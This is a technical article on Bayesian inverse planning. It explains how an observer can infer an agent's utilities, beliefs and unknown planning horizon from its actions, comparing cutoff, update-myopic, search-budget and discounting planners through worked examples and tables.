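# Planning Horizon as a Latent Variable in Bayesian Inverse Planning

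## Inferring what an agent wants when its planning horizon is unknown

Bayesian inverse planning is a method for inferring an agent's utilities and beliefs from its actions. An observer models how the agent plans, works out which actions the model would produce under different utilities and beliefs, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each combination is given the observed actions. Nearly every such model fixes the agent's planning horizon in advance. The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose consequences the agent considers when it chooses.

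A diner orders the same dish ten evenings in a row and never tries the new one. She may love the dish, or she may expect the new one to be bad. She may also be thinking only about tonight, and so ignoring much of the point of trying something new, which is that she could order it again. The ten orders alone don't show which explanation is right, and the difference matters to a friend who wants to do her a favour. The friend should leave her to it if she loves her dish, but might do well to order the new one for her if she never thinks past tonight.

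An observer who assumes that the diner plans for all ten evenings rules out short-sightedness before seeing any of her orders. The probability that should have gone to short-sightedness then goes to love of the familiar dish, low expectations of the new one, or chance. The alternative is to treat the horizon as a latent variable, an unobserved quantity with a probability distribution instead of a fixed value, and infer it together with her utilities and beliefs.

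### States, actions, utilities and beliefs

A state describes everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. An action is something the agent can do in a state, and a transition rule gives the probability of each state that might follow. Utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) illustrate these terms with golf in *Action understanding as inverse planning*. The state is the current hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball. An action is a choice of club and type of shot. Each shot lowers utility by one point, so a rational player tries to take few shots.

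The agent's belief is a probability distribution over the things it cannot see directly, such as the quality of a dish it has never tasted. The agent updates this belief by Bayes' rule as it makes observations. The observer also uses Bayesian inference to learn about the agent, so the reasoning happens at two levels.

When outcomes are uncertain, the agent compares actions by expected utility, the average utility of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller, John Salvatier and Daniel Filan with chapters dated 2016 to 2019, describes Tom choosing between two restaurants. A bad meal has a utility of −10 for him, a good one 6 and a spectacular one 8. The Italian restaurant serves these with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, so its expected utility is 0.2 × (−10) + 0.6 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 =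 3.2. The French restaurant is more consistent, with probabilities 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, and its expected utility is 5.3.

A perfectly rational Tom would go to the French restaurant every time. Real people do not behave like that, so the usual model is softmax choice, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

C(a; s) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a))

Here C(a; s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s, while C alone is the planning horizon. EU is expected utility, and ∝ means "proportional to", so one gets the probabilities by computing the right-hand side for every available action and dividing each value by the total. The noise parameter α sets how closely the agent follows its expected utilities. Tom picks the French restaurant 89% of the time with α = 1, 55% with α = 0.1, and 50% with α = 0.

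Adding the same amount to every utility in the formula does not change the choice probabilities, so an observer can infer only the differences between utilities from an agent's choices. "Preference strength" refers to these differences. Because α multiplies them, an agent with strong preferences and a lot of noise can choose exactly like one with weak preferences and little noise.

Softmax is popular because it is mathematically convenient and because psychologists have tested it on human choices. It also has the sensible property that serious mistakes are rare. *Modeling Agents* compares the softmax agent to a person who takes inefficient routes when little is at stake but is more careful when a lot is. However, softmax treats errors as random, so its noise parameter poorly describes someone who keeps making the same mistake, such as smoking every day while trying to quit.

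### Reasoning back from actions to wants

For a hypothesis about what the agent wants, Bayes' rule reads:

P(hypothesis | actions) ∝ P(actions | hypothesis) × P(hypothesis)

P(hypothesis) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to the hypothesis before seeing any actions. P(actions | hypothesis) is the likelihood, which comes from the softmax formula. The left-hand side is the posterior.

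Suppose a commuter comes to a fork each morning, with a café to the left and a library to the right. Under the coffee hypothesis, she values the café at 1 and the library at 0, and under the book hypothesis these values are reversed. The observer assigns prior probabilities of 0.3 to coffee and 0.7 to books, and assumes α = 1. A coffee lover then turns left with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731, and a book lover with probability 0.269.

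She turns left. The prior times the likelihood is 0.3 × 0.731 = 0.219 for coffee and 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.188 for books. Dividing the coffee value by the sum of the two gives a posterior of 0.54 for coffee. If she turns left again the next morning, the same calculation starting from 0.54 gives 0.76.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed planner. If the observer had assumed α = 3, a single left turn would have raised the probability of coffee from 0.3 to 0.90. The planning horizon makes no difference in this example, because each turn brings its reward immediately and doesn't affect later mornings.

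### Task length, planning horizon, discounting and noise

The horizon comes in when an action now affects what the agent can get later. Expected utility then has to include the future:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′)]

U(s, a) is the utility the agent gets immediately, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the agent expects to take there, and E is an average over both. The formula is recursive, moving one step further into the future each time, so it needs a stopping point. In the standard model the recursion stops when the task ends, but for a short-sighted agent it stops sooner.

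Four quantities are easy to confuse. Task length (T) is the number of steps the task lasts, a fact about the world that the observer knows. The planning horizon (C) is a property of the agent, which the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes as how far the agent "looks into the future" when deciding. The book notes that a dog will plausibly run now for a reward soon but will not work towards something months away, whereas people will do so for a holiday. The discount factor (γ) is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. The noise parameter (α) describes how reliably the agent picks the action it rates highest, however far ahead it has looked.

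The terminology is confusing because "horizon" often means task length in the literature. *Modeling Agents* uses "time horizon" in that sense and calls the distance the agent looks ahead a "cutoff" or "bound".

A small example from the same book shows how the four come apart. An agent stands at 0 on a line of whole numbers and can step left, step right or stay. Being at 3 is worth 1, and everywhere else is worth 0. The agent gets four actions and collects the utility of whatever position it is in when it acts, so three steps to the right put it at 3 just in time for its last action. With α = 100 there is almost no noise. Changing the settings has these effects on its opening move:

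| Setting | Chance that the first step is to the right |
|---|---|
| Task length 4, horizon 4, no discounting, α = 100 | almost 100% |
| Task length cut to 3 | 33% |
| Task length 4, horizon cut to 3 | 33% |
| Discount factor 0.5 | almost 100% |
| α cut to 1 | 40% |
| Discount factor 0.5 and α cut to 1 | 34% |

With only three actions, the agent cannot collect the reward, so all three moves are equally good and it picks at random. An agent with a horizon of three in a four-step task also picks its first move at random, because it could collect the reward on the fourth step but plans only three steps ahead.

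Discounting alone barely changes the agent's behaviour here. At γ = 0.5 the reward keeps an eighth of its value, which an agent with almost no noise still prefers to nothing. A cutoff gives distant rewards no weight, whereas a discount factor gives them a small weight whose effect on behaviour depends on α. In the last row, that effect has practically vanished.

The noisy agent's 40% is close to the short-sighted agent's 33%, so an observer who saw only the first move could hardly tell them apart. The next move is more informative. Suppose each agent happens to step right and reaches 1. The reward is now within three steps, so the short-sighted agent, if it replans, goes right almost every time, while the noisy agent does so with probability 0.47. An observer can hope to detect a short horizon because the errors it produces follow a pattern.

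Steep discounting is a fourth possible explanation for the diner's ten orders, and it closely resembles not thinking beyond tonight. Exploration sacrifices some immediate reward for later benefit, so an agent that discounts steeply explores less, even if it looks arbitrarily far ahead.

### How the horizon became something to infer

The approach comes from cognitive science, where researchers asked how people infer each other's goals so easily. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that observers invert a model of rational action. In the 2009 paper, Baker and colleagues tested this with animations of agents moving through simple mazes. In the first experiment, 16 participants rated how likely an agent was to be heading for each of three marked goals, and the researchers compared these ratings with the posteriors of several models.

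In the simplest model compared, an agent pursues one fixed goal, so noise is the only available explanation for a detour. Models in which the agent could change its goal or have subgoals matched people's judgments significantly better. People seem to look for a reason behind odd behaviour before they put it down to randomness. But every agent in these models planned all the way to its goal and knew the maze perfectly, so the hypotheses did not include a short horizon or a mistaken belief, two of the possible explanations for the diner's behaviour.

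Evans argued in his 2015 MIT thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, that mistaken beliefs and inefficient plans make an agent's preferences harder to infer, and that even the possibility of them does so. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) inferred preferences, beliefs and biases together and compared the results with human judgments. They described an agent by its utility function, prior belief, noise parameter, discount rate, and a type specifying whether it discounts and, if so, whether it foresees its own changes of mind. They did not include a limit on how far ahead the agent plans. Their discounting was hyperbolic, meaning that the weight on future rewards falls steeply with delay at first and then levels off, which leads agents to make plans and later abandon them.

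*Modeling Agents* added a planning cutoff, C, to the quantities to infer about an agent. C is a whole number from 1 to infinity, and it can limit either the rewards the agent counts or the learning it anticipates. The book also generalizes the ambiguity in the diner example. An agent that does not explore may be short-sighted, or it may have a low opinion of the options it has not tried.

### Why models fix a long horizon, and what that assumes

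Models that infer an agent's goals still usually assume a fixed planning horizon. In a post for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Steinhardt and Evans define inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning counterpart of inverse planning. They assume the decision problem has either a known horizon or a discount rate, and omit both from the notation for simplicity. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer an agent's goal from a single snapshot, without a record of its actions. They still treat the discount factor as given and assume that the agent plans the whole route.

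There are decent reasons to assume that an agent plans over the full length of its task. A rational agent considers every consequence of its actions, so the full length looks like the neutral choice, and a shorter horizon needs justification. Many test problems end naturally when the agent reaches its goal. The computation is also manageable, at least when the agent knows the state of the world. The number of possible futures grows rapidly with each added step, but a program can avoid most of the repeated work by storing intermediate results. For tasks with no fixed end, a discount factor keeps the sum of future utilities finite.

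These reasons mostly concern convenience or ideal rationality, and neither kind is much evidence of how far ahead a particular person plans. Exact planning becomes intractable even for simple-looking problems once an agent has to plan for what it might learn, so anyone with limited time has reason to cut planning short.

The default also carries an assumption about values. If the agent considered everything up to the end of the task, then it weighed any later benefit it passed up and, noise aside, did not want it enough. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. Their standard model assumes that she plans optimally apart from softmax noise. After six days of waiting, it assigns a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally does the work, the estimate jumps back to roughly where it began,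 because the model can account for the whole sequence only as heavy noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring. Alice's planning is distorted by discounting rather than by a cutoff, but the standard model makes the same mistake of treating a fault in planning as a lack of desire.

Assuming too short a horizon is no safer. In another of their examples, someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. The right model would predict all 100, but with a small error in how it represents the plan, it could get more than one day wrong and so predict less accurately than the wrong model. The assumed horizon can therefore greatly change what the observer concludes about the person's values while barely changing how well the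 model predicts the person's behavior.

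## Choosing what "horizon" means in the planner model

An observer who wants to infer how far ahead an agent plans first has to decide how a short horizon affects the agent's planning. A short-sighted agent might ignore every reward after a certain step. It might count all the rewards but not account for what it will learn along the way. It might search a few steps ahead and estimate the rewards beyond that, stop searching when it reaches a limit on computation, or give less weight to a reward the longer it has to wait. Each of these is a different planner with a different parameter, and they often predict different actions.

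The observer can't settle this choice from the data alone. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) describes a planner as a rule that turns a problem and a set of parameters, such as utilities and a discount factor, into behaviour. To work backwards from behaviour, the observer fixes some of these parameters and infers the others. If the observer fixes none of them, almost any utilities will fit the behaviour because the planner can vary freely too, and the observer learns nothing. In the paper's table of common planners, every planner with a utility function also has a discount factor, and none has a cutoff, so an observer who wants a cutoff has to add one.

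A small example helps to compare the options. Someone stands in a corridor with a reward worth 5 two steps to her left and a reward worth 8 six steps to her right. She knows where both are. She receives each reward on the step that reaches it, and nothing else has any value. She can't turn back once she sets off, so her only choice is the direction of her first step. If she considers the whole task, she goes right.

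### Ignoring rewards after a cutoff

The reward-myopic planner acts as if the task ended C steps from now. The easiest way to write it down is to borrow a device from Evans and colleagues, who gave the expected-utility recursion a delay index, d. The index is 0 for the choice the agent is really making and goes up by one with each step it imagines. They used d to shrink later rewards, for hyperbolic discounting. A cutoff uses it to stop the recursion:

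EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)] if d < C

EU(s, a, d) = 0 if d ≥ C

With C = 3, the agent adds up only the utilities at delays 0, 1 and 2. The sum ends sooner if the task does. The agent then chooses by softmax over the values at d = 0.

The agent resets d to 0 at its next real choice and plans again, so the cutoff moves forward with it. In an example from *Modeling Agents*, the task lasts 1,000 steps. The agent considers rewards up to step 5 when choosing its first action, up to step 6 when choosing its second, and so on. But when it plans, it assumes that its future self at delay d will consider only the remaining C − d steps, so it plans for a future self who is more short-sighted than it will really be.

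In the corridor, she goes left if C is between 2 and 5 and right if it is 6 or more. Replanning changes nothing there, because she can't turn back. It matters when both rewards lie in the same direction. Suppose she takes one step forward and can then either go through a side door to the reward of 5 or walk five more steps to the reward of 8. With C = 5, she sets out for the reward of 5 because it is the only one within her horizon. One step later, the reward of 8 is five steps away, so she changes her mind and walks past the door. With C = 6, she takes the same path but plans from the start to reach the reward of 8.

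The main argument for this planner is that it needs less computation than exact planning. Exact planning considers every state the agent might reach during the task, whereas a reward-myopic agent considers only states near the ones it visits. It also often performs well. *Modeling Agents* tests it on a bandit problem, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with uncertain payoffs. One option pays 1.5 a quarter of the time and the other pays 1 half the time. Over 100 rounds, an agent with C = 1 and fairly noisy choices earned close to 0.5 per round, the average from always picking the better option. The noise helps because it makes the agent try options it would otherwise neglect.

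The planner is much less convincing when rewards are rare. Like the short-sighted agent on the number line, it moves at random if no reward lies within C steps, which happens in the corridor at C = 1. If C is below 40, a commuter forty steps from her station would wander until she happened to come within range of it. Costs make the problem worse. Climbing a mountain is unpleasant all the way to the top, so a climber whose cutoff falls short of the summit has no reason to continue. One remedy is to give the agent artificial short-term rewards that stand in for later ones. An estimate of later rewards, discussed below, does this more systematically.

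### Ignoring what one will learn after a cutoff

The update-myopic planner counts every reward until the end of the task. Its mistake concerns its own beliefs, because it assumes that it will stop learning from observations after C steps. To write this down, let b be the agent's belief and o what it observes after acting. The recursion keeps its usual form:

EU_b(s, a, d) = U(s, a) + E[EU_b′(s′, a′, d + 1)]

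The change is in b′, the belief that the agent imagines having at the next step:

b′(s′) ∝ L × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

L = P(o | s′, a) if d < C, and L = 1 if d ≥ C

The sum over all the states the agent might have been in gives where the action has probably taken it. L is the likelihood of the observation. Multiplying by L is ordinary Bayesian learning, and setting L to 1 means that the agent learns nothing from the observation. After the cutoff, the imagined agent still keeps track of where it has walked but no longer learns from what it sees. The real agent keeps learning, so this planner too has a wrong model of its future self.

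In the corridor there is nothing to learn, so an update-myopic person goes right whatever her cutoff is.

The diner who never tries the new dish illustrates the difference between the two cutoffs. Suppose her usual dish is worth 6 to her, the new one is equally likely to be worth 3 or 8, and one taste will settle which. She has ten evenings left. If she is reward-myopic with C = 1, she compares 6 with an average of 5.5 and orders the usual dish every night. If she is update-myopic with C = 1, she considers both what she can learn tonight and how she can use it on the nine evenings that follow. Trying the new dish gives her 5.5 on average tonight. On each later evening she can choose the better dish, which is worth 7 on average. The total is 5.5 + 9 × 7 = 68.5, against 60 for ten evenings of the usual dish, so she tries the new one. An observer who reports a horizon of one step therefore has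 to specify whether the diner is reward-myopic or update-myopic.

The update-myopic planner fails when the agent has to travel before it can learn. *Modeling Agents* illustrates this with the Restaurant Search problem. A visitor to a foreign city wants somewhere to eat but has no phone, and can judge a restaurant only by walking up to it and seeing how busy it is. Restaurant A has a known quality of 3. B and C could be anything from 0 to 5. D and E are further away, and the visitor knows that one is a 5 and the other a 0, but not which. Each step reduces the visitor's utility by only 0.01.

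The best plan is to walk to D and E, look inside, and eat at the better one, which is a 5. A visitor with a low cutoff expects to be unable to tell the two apart when she gets there, so she values each at only 2.5, less than A. She either goes straight to A or looks at B or C first if one of them is close enough. If she looks at B, eats there if it is a 4 or a 5, and otherwise goes to A, she gets 3.5 on average, before subtracting anything for the walk.

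This weakness does not show up in bandit problems, because the agent can check any option immediately. Even with C = 1, it can see the value of every possible observation, and it needs far less computation than exact planning.

Bandits are also where the best-known evidence for this planner comes from. Zhang and Yu (2013), in *Forgetful Bayes and myopic planning*, reanalysed the choices of 451 people who had each played 20 games with four options and 15 choices per game. Their partly myopic rule, known as the knowledge gradient, assumes that the next choice is the last one from which the player will learn. It scores each option as

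expected payoff now + choices left afterwards × expected improvement in the best known payoff

For the diner's new dish this is 5.5 + 9 × 1 = 14.5, against 6 for the usual one. The gap of 8.5 is the same as before.

The rule fitted people's choices best when Zhang and Yu combined it with forgetful learning, in which players believe that the payoffs change from time to time. The players had been told that the payoffs were fixed, but they behaved as if the payoffs changed about every five choices. The combination fitted the choices better than optimal planning, random exploration at a constant rate, or staying after a win and switching after a loss.

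This result is more of historical interest than conclusive. The researchers compared a learning cutoff of one step with full planning and with rules that don't plan, but they didn't test cutoffs of two or three steps. To save computing time, they also took the optimal planner's rate of change from the fit of its rival, which put the optimal planner at a disadvantage. When they fitted the myopic rule to choices simulated by an optimal planner, it gave those choices an average probability of over 90%, so it is hard to tell the two apart using games like these. When they fitted each person separately, random exploration did almost as well overall and was closer to what people did early in a game.

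Later work still supports the general idea that people plan less than optimally. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) cite work by Binz and Schulz (2022) in which models with limited computation predicted human choices better than unlimited ones. Much of the other research they review is about how deeply people search, and modeling that requires a different planner.

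### Searching a few steps and estimating the rest

A chess player doesn't look three moves ahead and then assume that the game is worthless from there on. She looks three moves ahead and judges the position. The recursion for this planner is the same as for the reward-myopic one while d < C, but it ends with an estimate instead of zero:

EU(s, a, C) = V̂(s)

V̂(s) is what the agent thinks everything after state s will be worth. If V̂ is zero everywhere, this is the reward-myopic planner again.

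Suppose she searches two steps in the corridor. Going left gets her 5. Going right takes her to a spot four steps short of the 8, so she values going right at whatever she thinks that spot is worth. She goes left if her estimate is below 5. If it is above 5, perhaps because she has been there before, she goes right, just as she would if she had planned all six steps. When she does search six steps, her estimate makes no difference because the search reaches the reward.

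The observer who sees her go right therefore can't conclude that she looks six steps ahead. Kim and colleagues show more generally that, in their own planner, if the estimate is exactly right, the agent ranks its actions the same way at every search depth, so depth affects behaviour only where the estimate is wrong.

This is why an observer has to model the horizon and the estimate together. An observer who assumes that V̂ is zero will attribute a long horizon to an experienced person who really looks two steps ahead and remembers the rest. But if V̂ can take any value, it can explain nearly everything the person does, and the observer will learn little about how far ahead she plans. It is more sensible to constrain V̂ without fixing it at zero, either by tying it to something known about the agent, such as the routes she has walked before, or by giving it a prior that allows only certain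 kinds of error.

There is decent evidence for this planner. Kim and colleagues report that in a three-stage choice task, published by Keramati and colleagues in 2016, a mixture of planning depths fitted people's choices better than any single depth, with values learned from past outcomes covering the steps beyond that depth. Van Opheusden and colleagues used a similar model of search in 2023 and found that people plan more deeply as they become experts at a game.

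Kim and colleagues fitted planners of this kind to 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. All the planners shared one reward function but summed rewards over different depths, from 2 to 10 steps on the crossing task and from 12 to 24 on the highway. Another part of the model estimated how likely each depth was in each situation. The table shows how often each version's most probable action matched the person's action in episodes held out from fitting.

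| Model | Road crossing | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, planning without a cutoff | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Mixture of depths, fixed within an episode | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of depths that changes with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |

Letting the depth change with the situation helped more than mixing depths in fixed proportions. A single C may therefore describe a person poorly, because the same person may look further ahead in one place than in another. The figures are also weak evidence about which planner is the true one, because a model that copied people's actions, without any reward function or planning, predicted them even better, at 68.9% and 79.4%.

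### Planning until the budget runs out

The planners so far measure the horizon in steps. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, limit the agent's effort instead. Their agent has a search budget, η, which is the largest number of states it will examine before it stops thinking and acts. It draws a new budget at random every time it plans:

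η ~ NegativeBinomial(r, q)

One can picture an agent that, after each state, wants either to continue, with probability q, or to give up. It stops searching once it has wanted to give up r times. With r = 2 and q = 0.95, for example, the average budget is 38 states. When r is greater than 1, medium budgets are the most common, because very short searches are of little use and very long ones take a lot of effort.

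The agent spends its budget on the states that look most promising. It scores each state s by

f(s) = c(s) + h(s)

Here c(s) is the cost of getting to s, and h(s) is a rough estimate of the distance from there to the goal. The search favors states with lower scores, choosing which to examine next with probability proportional to exp(−f(s)/τ), where τ sets how random the search is. (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues write γ for τ, but their γ is not a discount factor.) When the budget runs out, the agent has a partial plan that leads to the last state it selected. It follows this plan and plans again only when it reaches the end or an unexpected state.

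How far ahead such an agent looks depends on its surroundings as well as its patience. With three options at every step, it must examine 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 states to cover everything up to three steps away. In the corridor, it needs to examine only eight to reach both rewards. The same agent can seem far-sighted in a corridor and short-sighted in a maze without any change in r or q. An observer who uses this planner infers the budgets, or the r and q behind them, and treats the number of steps as a consequence of them.

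The planner also works when rewards are rare. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues contrast it with earlier models that give no value to anything beyond a horizon. In one of their examples, an agent wants a gem behind locked doors. It uses its only key on the first door, which brings it closer to the gem, without realising that it needed to collect two more keys first. A reward-myopic agent would have moved at random if the gem were beyond its horizon. This agent's mistake is understandable, and an observer can still infer that it wanted the gem.

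The drawback is that the observer has many more things to specify: a search method, a guess at distances and a level of search noise. The observer can also easily mistake a poor guess at distances for a small budget, the same problem that arises with V̂. The random budgets and partial plans are unobserved too, so exact inference is intractable and the observer needs the approximate algorithms in the next section.

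### Weighting rewards by their delay

A discount factor has no cutoff at all:

EU(s, a) = U(s, a) + γ × E[EU(s′, a′)]

Researchers often call the discount factor γ a horizon anyway. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies several experts who share a reward function but have different, unknown discount factors, which it treats as their planning horizons. The usual conversion to steps is 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and γ = 0.99 to 100. This is the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² + …, so a reward of 1 on every step forever is worth as much to the discounting agent as 1/(1 − γ) undiscounted rewards of 1.

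This rule of thumb works for steady streams of reward, but it doesn't show how the weights are spread out. With γ = 0.9, about 35% of the total weight falls after the tenth step. For the corridor, the next table compares the reward-myopic planner, the search with an estimate, and the discount factor. The last column applies the softmax formula to the first step with α = 1.

| Planner | Value of going left | Value of going right | Chance of going right |
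|---|---|---|---|
| Reward cutoff, C = 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Reward cutoff, C = 2 to 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Reward cutoff, C = 6 or more | 5 | 8 | 95% |
| Search of 2 steps, V̂ = 4 on the right | 5 | 4 | 27% |
| Search of 2 steps, V̂ = 6 on the right | 5 | 6 | 73% |
| Search of 2 steps, V̂ = 8 on the right | 5 | 8 | 95% |
| Discount factor 0.5 (about 2 steps) | 2.5 | 0.25 | 10% |
| Discount factor 0.8 (about 5 steps) | 4 | 2.6 | 20% |
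| Discount factor 0.9 (about 10 steps) | 4.5 | 4.7 | 56% |
| Discount factor 0.95 (about 20 steps) | 4.75 | 6.2 | 81% |
| Discount factor 0.99 (about 100 steps) | 4.95 | 7.6 | 93% |

The chance of going right jumps from under 1% to 95% when the cutoff C goes from 5 to 6, but rises gradually as the discount factor γ increases. The discounting agent starts to prefer the 8 when γ⁴ is greater than 5/8, or γ is greater than about 0.89. The rule of thumb 1/(1 − γ) converts this to a horizon of about nine steps, although the reward is only six steps away. An agent with γ = 0.83, which corresponds to about six steps, still prefers to go left. An observer who fits a discount factor and reports 1/(1 − γ) as the number of steps the agent looks ahead may therefore be wrong by several steps.

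Kim and colleagues prove that no value of γ can reproduce a cutoff, because the powers of γ never reach zero. A large enough distant reward can therefore always change a discounting agent's choice. With γ = 0.8, she goes right once the far reward is worth more than 12.2, but with a cutoff of 5 and no estimate of what lies beyond, she would ignore even a reward of 1,000.

The planners also differ in whether the person changes their mind. In the version of the corridor with the side door, a person with C = 5 set out for the reward of 5 and then walked past it. Without noise, a discounting person never does that, because each step toward the two rewards increases both values by the same factor and so keeps their order the same.

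Discounting future rewards gradually may be more realistic than ignoring everything past a cutoff. Economists usually treat discounting as a preference for having things sooner, but Gabaix and Laibson (2017) argue that it can also come from the difficulty of forecasting. Someone who can't forecast the distant future well has reason to give it less weight in her decisions, even if she would be just as happy to have a reward later. In their framework, people discount less when they have relevant experience or take time to think, and more when they are distracted. If that is right, a fitted γ partly measures how well the person can foresee the outcome, and it should change with the situation, as Kim and colleagues found that search depth does.

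### Matching the planner to the task

The task usually rules out some of these options. If the agent already knows all the payoffs, an update cutoff has no effect on its behavior, so the observer can't infer the cutoff from any amount of data. If rewards are few and distant, a plain reward cutoff predicts aimless wandering, so an estimate or a search budget is more believable. A plain cutoff makes the most sense when rewards come often and the agent is new to the task, because the agent has little to base an estimate on. A discount factor is the natural choice for tasks with no fixed end, as long as the observer doesn't read it as a number of steps.

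If several planners remain plausible, the observer can keep more than one. *Modeling Agents* infers only one of its two cutoffs at a time, but notes that inferring both at once is straightforward. The diner would then have two horizons, one for the evenings she cares about and one for the evenings on which she expects to learn something. Each addition multiplies the combinations the observer has to consider, and the observer has to solve the agent's planning problem again for each combination.

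## Computing a joint posterior over horizon, utilities and beliefs

Once the observer has chosen a planner, a hypothesis about the agent is a complete set of values for the planner's parameters. *Modeling Agents* writes it as a tuple:

θ = (U, α, b₀, k, ν, C)

U is the utility function and α the noise parameter. b₀ is the agent's belief before it observes anything, which for the diner includes her opinion of the dish she has never tried. The agent discounts hyperbolically, multiplying a utility d steps away by 1/(1 + kd), so it doesn't discount when k = 0. ν specifies whether a discounting agent foresees its own changes of mind (Sophisticated) or not (Naive). C is the planning horizon, for either rewards or learning.

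Inferring all six at once is rarely sensible. Both k and C reduce the influence of distant rewards, so in the examples in the book's chapter on joint inference, the observer infers one of them with the other switched off. Some utilities in U must also be fixed, because choices depend only on α times the differences between utilities. In the book's example of someone who puts off a task, the work has a utility of −1 and each day of waiting has a utility of −0.1, and the observer infers the unknown reward for finishing relative to those values.

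### Replaying the agent's beliefs

The data are a record of states, observations and actions, (sᵢ, oᵢ, aᵢ) for each step i from 0 to n. Given a hypothesis θ, the probability of each step in the record is a product of three factors:

P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, aᵢ₋₁) × P(oᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ₋₁) × P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, U, α, k, ν, C)

The first two factors describe how the world changes and what the agent gets to see. They don't depend on what the agent wants or how it plans, so they are the same for every θ and cancel when the observer normalises. That leaves the factorised posterior:

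P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) ∏ P(aᵢ | sᵢ, bᵢ, U, α, k, ν, C)

Each remaining factor is the softmax probability of the action the agent took. The initial belief b₀ affects it through bᵢ, the agent's belief at step i. The observer can't see bᵢ but can work it out by starting from b₀ and replaying the agent's observations in order:

bᵢ(s′) ∝ P(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ₋₁) × Σ P(s′ | s, aᵢ₋₁) bᵢ₋₁(s)

The replay uses every observation, even for an update-myopic agent, because such an agent stops updating its beliefs only in the futures it simulates. The delay index d drops out because it is 0 at every real choice.

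Suppose the diner has two evenings left. The new dish is worth 8 to her when it comes out well and 3 when it comes out badly. A good cook makes it well 80% of the time and a careless one 20%, so the dish is worth 7 on average with a good cook and 4 with a careless one. She doesn't know which kind of cook the restaurant has. She orders the new dish on the first evening, it comes out badly, and she goes back to her usual dish on the second.

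The observer assumes a reward-myopic planner with α = 3 and no discounting. The horizon is either one evening or two, the usual dish is worth either 5 or 6 to her, and her initial probability that the cook is good is either 0.5 or 0.8. This makes eight hypotheses, each with a prior of 1/8. Replaying the bad dish takes a diner who started at 0.5 down to 0.2, and one who started at 0.8 down to 0.5. The observer then multiplies the probabilities of the two orders:

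| Horizon C | Usual dish worth | Initial belief in a good cook | Chance of ordering new first | Chance of ordering usual second | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
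| 2 | 5 | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The horizon makes no difference on the second evening, since there is nothing left to plan for.

To get a marginal posterior, the observer adds up the rows that share a value. The probability that the usual dish is worth 6 is 0.52, that she was optimistic about the cook is 0.48, and that she plans for both evenings is 0.54. These have barely moved from 0.5, but the joint posterior has moved a lot, with about 76% of it now on two combinations. Either the usual dish is worth 5 and she had an open mind about the cook, or it is worth 6 and she was optimistic. If her friend later learns that she was optimistic, the probability that the usual dish is worth 6 rises to 0.79, which he couldn't have worked out from the marginals.

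Evans and colleagues found a similar link between a belief and a utility in their model. An agent takes a long route past a closed noodle shop, and the observer doesn't know whether the agent knew it was closed. If the agent strongly believed the shop was open, the route is most plausible when the agent values noodles highly. If the agent believed the shop was closed, the route carries no information about how much it likes noodles.

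The simple product requires the observer to know what the agent saw. A friend who hears what the diner ordered but not how it tasted has to weight each possible taste by its probability. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) addresses this kind of problem with an observer who sees the agent's actions but only part of the environment, and who infers the agent's goal, the history of its beliefs and the true states together.

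### A prior over the horizon

The prior over C must give some probability to planning for the whole task. Otherwise the observer could never infer that the agent plans that far ahead, however it behaves, and the model would be as rigid as one with a fixed horizon.

In its example of an agent that doesn't explore, *Modeling Agents* gives C = 1 a probability of 0.4, C = 2 a probability of 0.2, and C = 3, 4, 6 and 10 a probability of 0.1 each. Under this prior, the probability of full-length planning depends on the task length T. Every C at or above T produces the same behaviour, so the probability is 0.6 in a two-step task, 0.3 in a four-step task and 0.1 in a nine-step task. An observer who uses the same prior for a longer task is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the agent is less likely to plan to the end.

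A safer prior would give full-length planning a fixed probability, such as one half, and divide the rest among the horizons from 1 to T − 1. With one half, a full planner and a short-sighted one start at even odds whatever the task length.

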